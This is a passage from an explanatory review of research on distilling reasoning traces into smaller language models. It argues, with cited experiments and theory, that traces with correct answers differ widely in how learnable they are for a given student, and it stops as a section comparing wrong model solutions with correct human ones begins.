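# Whether correct answers make good training data for reasoning models

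## Training on worked solutions, and why a correct one may not be learnable

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually teach it to do this, at least in part, by training it to imitate worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and similar subjects. The written steps are called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model being trained is the student, and the model or person whose solutions it imitates is the teacher. When the teacher is a model, this training is called distillation.

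A teacher model can produce far more traces than anyone could read, so developers need an automatic rule for choosing among them. The usual rule keeps a trace if its final answer is right. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) traces this rule to a common assumption that correctness mainly determines the quality of training data. The contrary argument is that a solution can be correct in every line and still be poor training data, because its steps differ too much from what the student can already produce.

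### Tokens, surprisal and the training loss

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by drawing a token according to those probabilities, appending it and repeating. The probability of a whole trace is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

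Supervised fine-tuning takes a fixed trace and adjusts the student's parameters so that this product rises. In practice the training program minimises the negative logarithm of the product, which turns it into a sum. For a problem x and a trace with tokens y₁ to y_T:

loss = −ln p(y₁ | x) − ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − ln p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each term is the surprisal of one token, measured in nats. A token to which the student gave probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, a token at 0.01 has 4.61, and a token at 0.98 has 0.02. Training also corrects less probable tokens more strongly. A model computes a raw score for each candidate token and then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the surprisal with respect to the right token's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the student gave that token. Training therefore pushes up the score of a token at 0.01 with strength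 0.99, and that of a token at 0.98 with strength 0.02.

Most of the training signal therefore comes from the tokens to which the student assigned the lowest probability. The formula doesn't account for why a token has high surprisal. The token may begin a step of reasoning that the student lacks, or the teacher may write "whence" where the student would write "so".

The formula also has the student predict every token with the trace's earlier tokens as context, even where the student would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In use, there is no trace, and the student continues from what it has just written. Researchers call text on-policy if the student itself produced it under the conditions of use, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else. A trace by a stronger model or a person is off-policy.

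### The answer filter and its record

In the standard method, a developer samples several traces for each problem, compares each final answer with the known one (or runs the program against its tests), discards the failures and fine-tunes the student on the rest. This check, called an answer filter, covers only the final answer and not the steps leading to it.

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early form of the recipe in *STaR*, with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J as both student and teacher. They prompted it with about ten worked examples, had it write a trace for every problem in a training set, and kept the traces that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on those traces, then repeated the process with the improved model writing the traces. They explicitly assumed that "rationales that lead to correct answers are of better quality" than the others. When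 the model got a problem wrong, they also showed it the answer as a hint and kept what it then wrote, a step they called rationalisation.

The results were good for their time. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options per question, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on bare answers. The loop raised its score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model thirty times its size that had trained on answers alone. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, the loop without hints raised accuracy by only seven points, from 3.1% to 10.1%.

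Three years later the Chinese company DeepSeek used the same kind of filter on a much larger scale. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the company sampled several responses per prompt from an intermediate version of its R1 model and kept only the correct ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning traces. The mathematical traces averaged about 6,100 tokens. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other material. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company then distilled the whole set into Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. These student models outscored their earlier versions. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) adds that the students with 32 and 70 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on mathematics and coding, and that distillation produced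 better small models than running R1's reinforcement learning on a small model directly.

This is the best case for the answer filter. It takes almost no compute per trace, needs no human reader, and works wherever a problem has a checkable answer. It also doesn't depend on the student model, so one data set can serve many students, as DeepSeek's did for models that varied nearly fifty-fold in size. Anyone who says the filter is inadequate has to explain why models trained on the filtered data are so strong.

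One gap in the case is that DeepSeek filtered for more than correct answers. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, because the raw output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read. Another is that the published results compare the distilled students only with the same models before distillation and with models trained by reinforcement learning, so they don't show how the students would have done on a different selection of correct traces.

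Keep-if-correct also has a mathematical justification. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates a standard reinforcement learning method. If the goal is to maximise the expected number of right answers, the gradient weights each sampled trace by one if its answer is right and by zero if it is wrong, which is what the filter does. But the expectation is over traces that the student itself samples, so the derivation does not cover distillation, which uses traces from a stronger model or a textbook.

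### Right answer, valid steps, learnability

Discussions of "correct" data tend to run together several properties that a trace can have separately.

The filter checks only whether the final answer is right, which does not guarantee that each step of the trace is valid. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples from their own data. One question describes a squirrel running up to its home and asks where the small dog is likely to be barking up. The model generated a trace stating that squirrels are not small dogs and that the answer was therefore "tree". The filter kept the trace because the answer was correct. An answer filter reveals less about the steps when it is easier to be right by accident. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, and simple word association raises that to about 30%. In multi-digit addition, a correct answer is much stronger evidence of correct steps,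 because faulty working almost always gives a faulty sum.

Whatever role closeness to the student plays, there is evidence that invalid steps harm training. When Zelikman and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, they collected more solutions that reached the right answer despite bad reasoning. The models they trained this way were consistently worse, and in arithmetic the written working gradually became meaningless.

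Learnability is how much training on a trace improves a given student on new problems, so it depends on both the trace and the student. A beginner may learn nothing from a fully valid proof in a research journal, while a specialist learns a technique from it. Learnability is the only one of these properties that nobody can determine by reading the trace. Measuring it requires training the student and testing it, and methods that take less compute, including surprisal, are proxies.

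Lei, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write solutions in six styles, removed those with wrong answers, and had another language model remove those with spurious steps. They then trained a small network, called a router, to decide which of the remaining traces each of two students should learn from. Their ablations, which switch off one part at a time, show that checking correctness helped both students, but give mixed support to the idea of fitting traces to students. Without the answer and step checks, the average over three benchmarks fell from 69.8 to 65.7 for the Mistral student and from 69.6 to 56.1 for the Gemma student. Without the router, Mistral's average did not fall (it was 70.0). Gemma's fell to 61.2, but nearly all of that drop came from a single benchmark, where the student scored lower than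 it had before any training.

### The argument and its premises

The case against relying on the answer filter runs as follows.

1. Fine-tuning raises the probability of a trace's tokens, each in the context of the trace's own earlier tokens.
2. In use, the student has to produce comparable steps on unfamiliar problems, in the context of its own earlier tokens.
3. A realistic amount of training moves the student only so far. If a step lies well outside what it can produce, the student will either fail to acquire it or memorise the wording without a rule that carries over to other problems.
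4. A right final answer does not show how far the steps lie from a particular student.

A filter that checks only answers will therefore keep some traces that a given student model can learn little from. We can't tell from this argument how many there are or how much they matter.

The claims about the loss and about use describe how these systems operate, and few people would contest them. The claim about the final answer is nearly true by definition, except that traces the student wrote itself are already close to its own way of writing. The argument depends mainly on the empirical claim that training can change the student only so much. A defender of the answer filter can reply that enough data will change the student as much as necessary, and DeepSeek's 800,000 samples give that reply some support.

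Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, call a trace correct if it leads to the right answer, and reachable if it lies in the high-probability region of the student's distribution, so that the student could plausibly have written every step. Ideally, they would choose the correct trace to which the student assigns the highest probability for each problem.

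A correct trace can be too hard for a model to learn from because it skips steps. One sample trace in DeepSeek's data concerns the sum of √((2k−1)² + a_k²) for k from 1 to n, where the a_k are positive numbers that add up to 17. The task is to find the n for which the smallest possible value of the sum is a whole number. A mathematician could write, "By Minkowski's inequality the minimum is √(n⁴ + 17²), which is whole only for n = 12." That is correct, and it is enough for a reader who can fill in the missing steps. The trace in the data set takes dozens of lines. It treats each term as the hypotenuse of a triangle, sets up Lagrange multipliers, adds the odd numbers to get n², turns the condition into (m − n²)(m + n²) = 289, goes through the factor pairs, rejects the one that would make n zero, and checks that 12⁴ + 17² is 145². A model that can do each of these steps may still be unable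 to get from the problem to "n = 12" in a single step. Training such a model on the short version teaches it to output a result it can't derive.

A solution may include every step and still be improbable for the student, because of its style or the reasoning moves it uses. Lei and colleagues give the example of solutions written as programs, which tend to help with algorithmic problems but add little to routine arithmetic. An unfamiliar format is perhaps the smaller problem, since a student can learn one from a modest number of examples. An opening substitution that the student would almost never try is harder to learn, because the trace shows the substitution but not why anyone would think of it. Surprisal rises in both cases, so it does not distinguish them.

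A trace can also depend on information that the student will not have when it solves new problems. Suppose the solution to the problem above began with "Let us try n = 12", and the writer chose 12 because of an answer key or a hint. The check succeeds and every line is valid, but even perfect imitation would not help the student with the next problem, because without a key or a hint it would be guessing which number to try.

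### How small deviations compound

Under certain assumptions, these problems get worse as traces get longer. If a trained student reproduces each step of a 50-step trace with probability 0.98, given that it has reproduced all the earlier ones, it reproduces the whole trace with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. If the probability per step is 0.90, the result is about 0.005, so a seemingly minor difference at each step changes the outcome by a factor of about seventy.

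The multiplication is just the chain rule of probability. But concluding that a student who does not reproduce the trace will fail means assuming that the student never finds another valid route and never notices and repairs a slip. Zhu and colleagues come close to assuming this when they write that in mathematics a single misstep invalidates everything after it. Without the assumption, 0.36 is a lower limit on the chance of a right answer, and the true chance may be far higher. Reasoning models do repair slips. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, began to interrupt and re-examine its own solutions without being shown how.

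*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves an upper bound on the student's error. When the student generates its own steps, its chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of its error rates at the individual steps, measured with the correct earlier steps given. With 50 steps and an error rate of 0.001 at each, the bound is 5%. At 0.02 per step, it reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. A longer chain therefore needs a lower error rate at each step to keep the same guarantee.

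Whether errors accumulate depends on what the student has learned. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, worked this out for a model simple enough to solve on paper. Their traces are successive steps of gradient descent on a linear regression problem, all of them correct. Their student is a simplified attention layer that learns to predict the next step and must then continue past the length of its training traces. There are four possible outcomes, depending on the number of examples in the context and the total number of training steps. The student may recover the exact procedure and continue indefinitely, or its error may stay bounded. The error may also accumulate uncorrected, so that the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps, or each step may amplify it, so that it grows exponentially. With few examples in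 the context, adding more correct traces at first made long runs worse, and only later stabilised them. The setting is far from language, so one should not apply its numbers to language models, but it does show that errors compound in only some trained students.

### Parity: the same answers, with and without the steps

Learning theory has an example in which the difference between two correct training sets is provable. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, which is the exclusive-or of all the bits. In the version theorists study, the input has d bits, and the student has to learn from examples to give the parity of an unknown subset of k of them.

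It is very hard for gradient-based training to find the relevant bits from inputs and right answers alone. Flipping any relevant bit flips the answer, so a guess that misses just one of them predicts no better than chance, and training has no partly right guess to improve on. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) explains the formal reason. Any two candidate subsets give uncorrelated answers over random inputs, so the part of the gradient that depends on which subset is the true one has a variance of at most G²/N, where G bounds the size of the model's gradients and N is the number of candidates. For 32 relevant bits out of 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so even very slight noise in the gradient drowns out that part. The failure is specific to learning by gradient, because the data contain enough information for Gaussian elimination, a routine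 method of linear algebra, to find the subset from roughly d examples.

When the trace includes the partial results, each new bit depends on just two earlier ones. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, the trace gives the parity of the first pair (1), the parity of the second pair (0), and then the parity of those two results (1), which is the answer. With 64 inputs, there are only 2,016 pairs to choose from at the start, and the right pair stands out in the gradient.

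Wies and colleagues proved the contrast for subsets of half the bits. Their student is a simple recurrent network in which only the hidden-layer weights change, trained by stochastic gradient descent with teacher forcing on the partial results. It reaches any desired error rate in a number of updates polynomial in d and the inverse of that error rate. Without the partial results, the error stays near one half for almost every subset unless the number of updates is exponential in d. A footnote limits this negative result to full gradient descent, since other researchers have shown that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from a specially constructed starting point. Wies and colleagues also extend the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time, provided that the trace lists enough intermediate values.

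Kim and Suzuki extended the result to transformers, the architecture of present language models, using a simplified version with one layer, attention that depends only on position, and a fixed function after it. When d is large, a single gradient step is enough to learn any such parity, given somewhat more than d² examples, a sufficiently accurate gradient and teacher forcing on the partial results. Their negative theorem assumes that k grows in proportion to d and that the error in the gradient is worst-case. If the student has to generate its own chain during training, it can still learn in log₂ k steps, but only with a mechanism that blanks out later results until the earlier ones have become informative.

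Experiments agree with the theory. Kim and Suzuki used 64-bit inputs and 100,000 examples, and their student that saw only answers stayed at chance. A student that generated its own chain without safeguards got better at the early partial results but never reached the answer, because its errors accumulated. A student trained with teacher forcing solved the problem. Wies and colleagues found that a much larger transformer could not learn the 32-bit version from answers alone in more than two million steps, but learned it easily with partial results. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained on chains were perfect at every length from 8 to 256 bits and fell to chance when the experimenters erased the chain. In other theoretical work, *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all the input bits when the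 trace shows the steps, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) restates the barrier for answer-only training and overcomes it with a staged method.

So two training sets can have the same problems and the same right answers, and one can be learnable while the other is not. A filter that checks only answers accepts both. This result is limited evidence about real traces, because parity is a worst case, the student models start with no training, and the comparison is between all of the steps and none. A published solution that omits a few lines of algebra is a much milder case of the same problem for a model that can already do a good deal of algebra.

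Traces can be hard to learn from even when they show every step. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) consider complete, correct traces from two sources that agree on every answer but work in different ways. Traces from either source alone would be easy to learn from. But they prove that when the two sources cover different kinds of problem, there are cases that no efficient algorithm can learn appreciably better than by guessing, even though every training trace is labelled with its source. In all such cases, the boundary between the two kinds of problem is itself hard to learn. A hard boundary is not enough to make the task hard, however, since a student may still work out the answers from the traces without knowing which source a problem belongs to. The proof concerns chains of simple threshold functions and rests on standard cryptographic assumptions.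 In the hard cases, a student could still do well if it were allowed two attempts per problem, one in each source's manner, with credit for the better one (a measure called pass@2), but it lacks a way to tell which manner a new problem calls for. Checking individual traces would not detect this problem, which is a reason to consider the composition of the data set as well.

### What a familiar trace can teach

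The main objection to the argument from closeness is that a student learns little from a trace it already finds likely. Under the loss formula, a token at probability 0.98 barely changes the student's weights, and a trace that the student would have written anyway, word for word, changes nothing. Zelikman and colleagues noticed this effect in their own method. Their model was most confident about the traces it wrote unaided, and these gave a weaker training signal than the traces it wrote with the hint, at least in the first round. They could not measure how much this mattered. Without hints, their loop also stalled once the model never solved any of the remaining problems.

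One can quantify the objection for on-policy traces. Suppose the student solves a problem once in eight attempts. The target of training only on its correct traces is a distribution in which each of them is eight times as likely as before. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average difference in log-probability) between the new distribution and the old is ln 8, or 2.08 nats for the entire trace, which equals the surprisal of three coin flips. The divergence is zero if the student always solves the problem, and if it never does, there are no correct traces to train on.

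Parity supports the objection too. An untrained student gives each bit a probability of about one half. For 32 relevant bits, the bare answer has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, while the full set of 31 results has a surprisal of 21.5. Yet the student learns from the full set and not from the bare answer. Surprisal alone therefore doesn't show whether a trace is within the student's reach or useful for training.

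Defenders of closeness can reply that a trace may be well within the student's reach and still far from what it usually writes, as the figures on compounding show. If a trace has 50 steps and the student gives each a probability of 0.90, no single step is unlikely, but the student would write the whole trace only about once in 200 attempts. Zhu and colleagues also select only from problems on which at least one of the student's sampled attempts was wrong, so the student always has something left to learn.

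Both sides can therefore accept that a useful trace is close enough for the student to reproduce but different enough to change it. They disagree about where in that range the best traces lie. Choosing the most likely correct trace, as in Zhu and colleagues' ideal, assumes that the best traces lie at the near end, but the form of the loss gives no reason to prefer the near end to the middle.

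## Correct solutions from strong models given to small models

If training can change a student model only to a limited extent, correct traces from a strong teacher should help a capable student more than a weak one. The weak student might do better with simpler traces that are just as correct. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this on ten students in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* and found roughly that pattern. Later experiments have supported some of their conclusions and weakened others.

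### The learnability gap

The students came from two families, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). All were "instruct" versions, already trained to follow requests. The problems came from the 7,500-problem training set of MATH, a collection of school competition mathematics.

Li and colleagues compared two pairs of teachers. The teachers in the first pair were the same size but wrote differently. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, writes long traces with frequent backtracking and checks, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes fairly direct solutions. In the second pair, both teachers wrote short solutions, but one had 72 billion parameters and the other 3 billion. A problem stayed in the training set only if both teachers in the pair had solved it, so both sets of traces covered the same problems and had correct final answers.

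A student's score was its average accuracy on five mathematics tests, ranging from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to competition problems (AMC 2023 and AIME 2024). The long-trace gap is the score after training on long traces minus the score after training on short ones. The large-teacher gap is the score after training on the large teacher's traces minus the score after training on the small teacher's. A negative gap means the student did better with the simpler traces.

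| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Gap | Large teacher | Small teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
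| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

In both families, the long-trace gap changes sign between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. This is the study's most important result because it shows that the value of a trace depends partly on the student. Every student trained on the same traces, so if the long solutions were simply worse, they would have been worse for the 32-billion-parameter student too.

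The evidence about teacher size is much weaker. The average weights the five tests equally, although AMC has only 40 problems and AIME only 30, so one AMC problem moves a student's average by half a point. Most of the 0.5-billion-parameter student's large-teacher gap comes from AMC, where it solved two problems after training on the large teacher's traces and seven after training on the small teacher's. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, its large-teacher gap was only 0.9 points, while the long-trace gap was 8.4 points for that student and 10.7 for the 1.5-billion one. When Li and colleagues repeated the teacher-size comparison with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 teachers, the gaps for students of 3 billion parameters or fewer ranged from −1.8 to +2.7. One reason the larger students did better with the large teacher is that the small teacher, which had 3 billion parameters, was weaker than they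 were.

The gap depends on a student's earlier training as well as its size. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in mathematics, had a much smaller long-trace deficit than the general model of the same size, and it gained more from the large teacher. Base models, which have not had instruction training, had larger deficits than their instruct versions. Li and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject. That would fit the argument from closeness, since earlier training determines which steps a student can already produce.

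They also examined which tokens the training had affected most. They had a trained 3-billion-parameter student write solutions, then checked how highly the untrained version would have ranked each token at the same point. The tokens that rose most in rank were mostly stylistic words, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". This is expected from the loss formula, which pushes hardest on tokens to which the student assigns low probability. A small student could therefore learn the style of long reasoning before it can do the reasoning. But this analysis covered only one student, and it does not show that larger students learn anything different.

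### Mixing hard and easy traces

Li and colleagues proposed a remedy called mix distillation, which combines one part harder traces with four parts easier ones. They reasoned that the mixture is closer to what a small student already writes. The 3-billion Qwen student scored 40.3 with long traces, 43.4 with short ones and 45.9 with the mixture. Mixing large-teacher and small-teacher traces gave 45.8, against 39.7 and 39.4 for the two sources alone. The 3-billion Llama student gained about two points over its best single source with both kinds of mixture. Answers averaged 3,385 tokens after training on long traces, 576 after short ones and 1,249 after the mixture.

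*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) reran these experiments with the released data and code and found a simpler explanation for at least part of the gain. The mixed runs used a batch size ten times as large, so with the same number of passes through the data they made a tenth as many parameter updates. When every run used the same batch size, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on the large teacher's traces alone did as well as one trained on the large-and-small mixture, or better. The paper did not repeat this test with the long-and-short mixture or with 3-billion-parameter students, so mixing may still help there, but the original evidence for it compares runs with very different numbers of updates.

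Kajitsuka and colleagues also measured the students' scores before distillation, which the original study had not reported. In most configurations, training on the correct traces had lowered the student's score. So when Li and colleagues found that a small student learned better from short traces, the short traces had often just lowered its score less than the long ones. Kajitsuka and colleagues don't settle on a cause, but they note that scores fell less in runs with fewer updates, which would make sense if training was pulling the students away from a well-tuned starting point.

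The long and short runs used the same settings, so this does not explain away the long-trace gap, but it does change how to interpret it. An instruct model has already been trained extensively on solutions chosen by its developer, and a few thousand more from another model may add little. If a student gets worse with either set of traces, comparing the two shows which set disrupts it less, which may not be the set that could teach it more.

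### Answers that never end

A small student trained on long traces might reason well but run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Li and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per answer, but they had the student choose the most probable token at every step, which makes long outputs prone to repetition.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, measured how much of the deficit comes from unfinished answers. They made a series of teachers by averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-answering one in different proportions. They did this for three pairs of models, one from the newer Qwen3 family, and trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, every student trained on the same problems, which all the teachers made from that pair had solved. The students sampled tokens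 according to their probabilities, so greedy decoding could not have caused any repetition.

Averaged over the nine combinations, students of the pure long-reasoning teachers scored 13.9% on MATH problems, and students of the pure short-answering teachers scored 24.3%. Depending on the combination, the long-trace students hit the token limit on 51% to 87% of their answers, and the short-trace students on 4% to 22%. Among finished answers, the long-trace students were more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but this comparison favors them because the answers they finished were mostly to easier problems.

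Unfinished answers account for much of the deficit, but a higher token limit would probably not remove it, because the students trained on long solutions had not learned how to finish one. Their training solutions averaged 2,100 to 3,100 tokens, while the students wrote 2,800 to 7,000 and often fell into loops. When asked how many divisors 196 has, one student divided it by one number after another until it reached the limit of 7,680 tokens. Cutting these students off after about 1,100 tokens and making them answer raised their average only to 16.0%.

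Kim and colleagues also linked this habit to one part of the change that training made to the students' weights. That part accounted for 47% to 72% of the change's squared size, depending on the combination. When they removed it, the average score rose to 24.7%, close to the students' 26.9% before training. The long correct traces had mostly taught these students a way of writing that interfered with what they could already do.

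### Whether more data closes the gap

A few thousand traces may have been too few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Through the Valley* by training nine students on 8,000 to 220,000 verified long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The students again sampled their answers.

Training on 8,000 traces lowered accuracy in every family, most of all in the small models. Gemma-3-1B dropped to about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 50% to 45%. With 16,000 traces, the 14-billion-parameter student rose well above its original accuracy, and with 32,000 the 1.5-billion-parameter student rose slightly above its own. The smallest models were still below their original accuracy after 220,000 traces, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B at 15%, down from 24%.

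More data therefore makes up the loss for students with at least 1.5 billion parameters, but not for the smallest ones at any amount Luo and colleagues tried. This may also help reconcile their results with DeepSeek's, since DeepSeek's smallest student had 1.5 billion parameters.

Luo and colleagues enlarged the batches along with the data, so every run made roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates. This rules out extra updates as the cause of the recovery. But the runs on larger data sets also had less noisy updates and repeated each trace fewer times, which may also have helped.

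They attribute the initial drop to students learning the style of the traces before the skill, with longer answers then giving errors more room to compound. In the Qwen students, the share of answers with some form of self-checking rose from under 5% to about 75% after only 8,000 traces. To separate the effect of length from that of mathematical knowledge, they wrote a test of plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations per problem. On this test, the 7-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell by 30% while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. In one example, a 3-billion-parameter student that had solved a sum before training calculated 11,250 + 59 as 11,299 afterwards. It rechecked the calculation several times, repeated the same mistake and declared each step correct. After 64,000 traces, the student checked the same sum and got it right.

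Traces can still help a small student that scores poorly straight after training on them, if reinforcement learning follows. Luo and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on 128,000 long traces and then continued with reinforcement learning. The student started this second stage below the baseline, which had not trained on the traces, but finished 13% above it. Students first trained on only 8,000 traces stayed behind throughout.

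### Tasks where the student has more to learn

Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks on which distillation would help. They chose 15 on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles such as closing nested brackets or tracking swapped objects. They also dropped the rule that both teachers must have solved a problem, since a developer would use every correct trace available. This time, distillation improved the students on most tasks.

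The long-trace gap largely disappeared in this comparison. Small students did better with the short teacher on only two of the ten tasks where distillation consistently helped. Averaged over all 15 tasks, even the 0.5-billion student did slightly better with the long teacher, at 49.1% against 46.9%. This is weaker evidence against the gap than it seems, because the puzzles did not require very long reasoning. The 3-billion student averaged 448 tokens per answer after training with the long teacher and 244 with the short one. That is less than a twofold difference, compared with the sixfold difference Li and colleagues saw in mathematics.

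The large-teacher gap, previously the weaker finding, held up better here, appearing in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation helped, this time with teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters. The 0.5-billion-parameter student's published task scores average 49.7% with the smaller teacher and 45.2% with the larger, while all the bigger students did better with the larger teacher. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most configurations ran once. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no stable gap, but none of the four was among the eight tasks where the gap had appeared.

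Stronger teachers also supplied more correct traces, an advantage that the original design had removed. On the bracket puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 90 of the training problems and the 14-billion-parameter one solved 49, giving the stronger teacher nearly twice as many traces. The gap between their students, in either direction, averaged 18.5 points when each teacher contributed all its correct traces and 3.3 points when both had to use the same problems. A strong teacher can therefore be the better choice because more of its solutions pass the answer filter, even if its individual traces are no easier to learn from.

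Capability gaps do not always predict how well a student learns. On multi-step arithmetic, the 0.5-billion-parameter student improved from 27% to 58% with the 14-billion teacher and to 89% with the 72-billion one, the opposite of what the learnability gap implies. On an object-counting task, the 7-billion student fell from 82% to between 40% and 56% with each of four teachers, although their traces also all had correct answers.

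Results from medicine more directly support the idea that correct traces mainly help a student with problems it can already nearly solve. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model before and after distillation on multiple-choice questions, using 64 sampled answers per question from the original model. On the MedQA test, distillation corrected 123 of the 196 questions where the right answer had been the second most common in the samples, but only 7 of the 48 where it had never appeared. On a larger test, MedMCQA, the figures were 225 of 712 and 4 of 287. The questions where the right answer never appeared are probably also harder, which may explain some of the gap, and choosing the right option is a much weaker test than producing the right steps.

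### Three teachers on the same queries

The source of the traces also matters for large student models. Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, collected responses from three strong reasoning models to the same 1.89 million queries. Each model retried each query until its response passed an automatic check. They then trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model separately on each of the three data sets, with the same settings.

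The data sets differed in length and in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. A perplexity of 2.5 corresponds to 0.92 nats per token, and a perplexity of 3.0 corresponds to 1.10. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the other three tests cover mathematics.

| Teacher | Mean tokens | Mean perplexity | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
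| AM-Thinking-v1 | 3,757 | 2.5 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 98.4 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 4,197 | 3.0 | 79.4 | 62.2 | 93.9 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,785 | 2.9 | 70.9 | 52.8 | 95.8 | 57.0 |

The queries, the student and the training settings were the same, so the differences in results must come from the responses. The student's AIME 2025 scores differed by 19.4 points between the best and worst sources, even though every response had passed the check. This is strong evidence that traces that pass a filter are not all equally good.

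The comparison by Tian and colleagues is much weaker evidence that closeness to the student explains the results. AM-Thinking-v1's traces had the lowest perplexity and produced the best student, but Qwen3's had the highest and still produced a better student than DeepSeek-R1's on three of the four tests. Tian and colleagues measured perplexity with a separate 32-billion-parameter model and removed high-perplexity responses using a different threshold for each teacher, which may have created some of the differences. They also interpret the lower training loss on AM-Thinking-v1's data as a sign that the data are more learnable, but training loss measures how hard the text is to predict on average, and text that is easy to predict may teach the student very little.

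Average length can't explain the ranking either, since the averages for the best and worst sources on AIME differ by fewer than 30 tokens. The spread of lengths might explain it. AM-Thinking-v1 wrote many very short and many very long mathematical solutions, and its student wrote short solutions on MATH-500 and long ones on AIME. The validity of the steps may also have varied, because the check for mathematics covered only final answers. About 42% of the queries were general conversation, for which the check was a score from another model.

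Tian and colleagues also used only one student. Li and colleagues could attribute part of a trace's value to the student because the same traces ranked differently for small and large models. With one student, Tian and colleagues can't tell whether AM-Thinking-v1's traces are better for every student or merely suit this one. The second explanation is plausible because AM-Thinking-v1's developers built it from Qwen2.5-32B, the same base model that Tian and colleagues used as the student.

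## Wrong solutions by models compared with correct solutions by people

The experiments with different teachers compared only correct traces, so they show that correct traces differ in value, but not how much correctness itself matters. A more direct test of correctness against closeness is to train one copy of a student on correct but unfamiliar solutions and another copy on wrong but familiar ones. Chandra and colleagues ran this test in *Shape of Thought*, using correct solutions by people and wrong solutions by a language model.

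### The three training sets

The four tasks were MATH, GSM8K, MBPP and Countdown. MBPP is a collection of about 1,000 short Python exercises. In Countdown, the solver gets three or four numbers and must write an equation that uses each of them once to reach a target.

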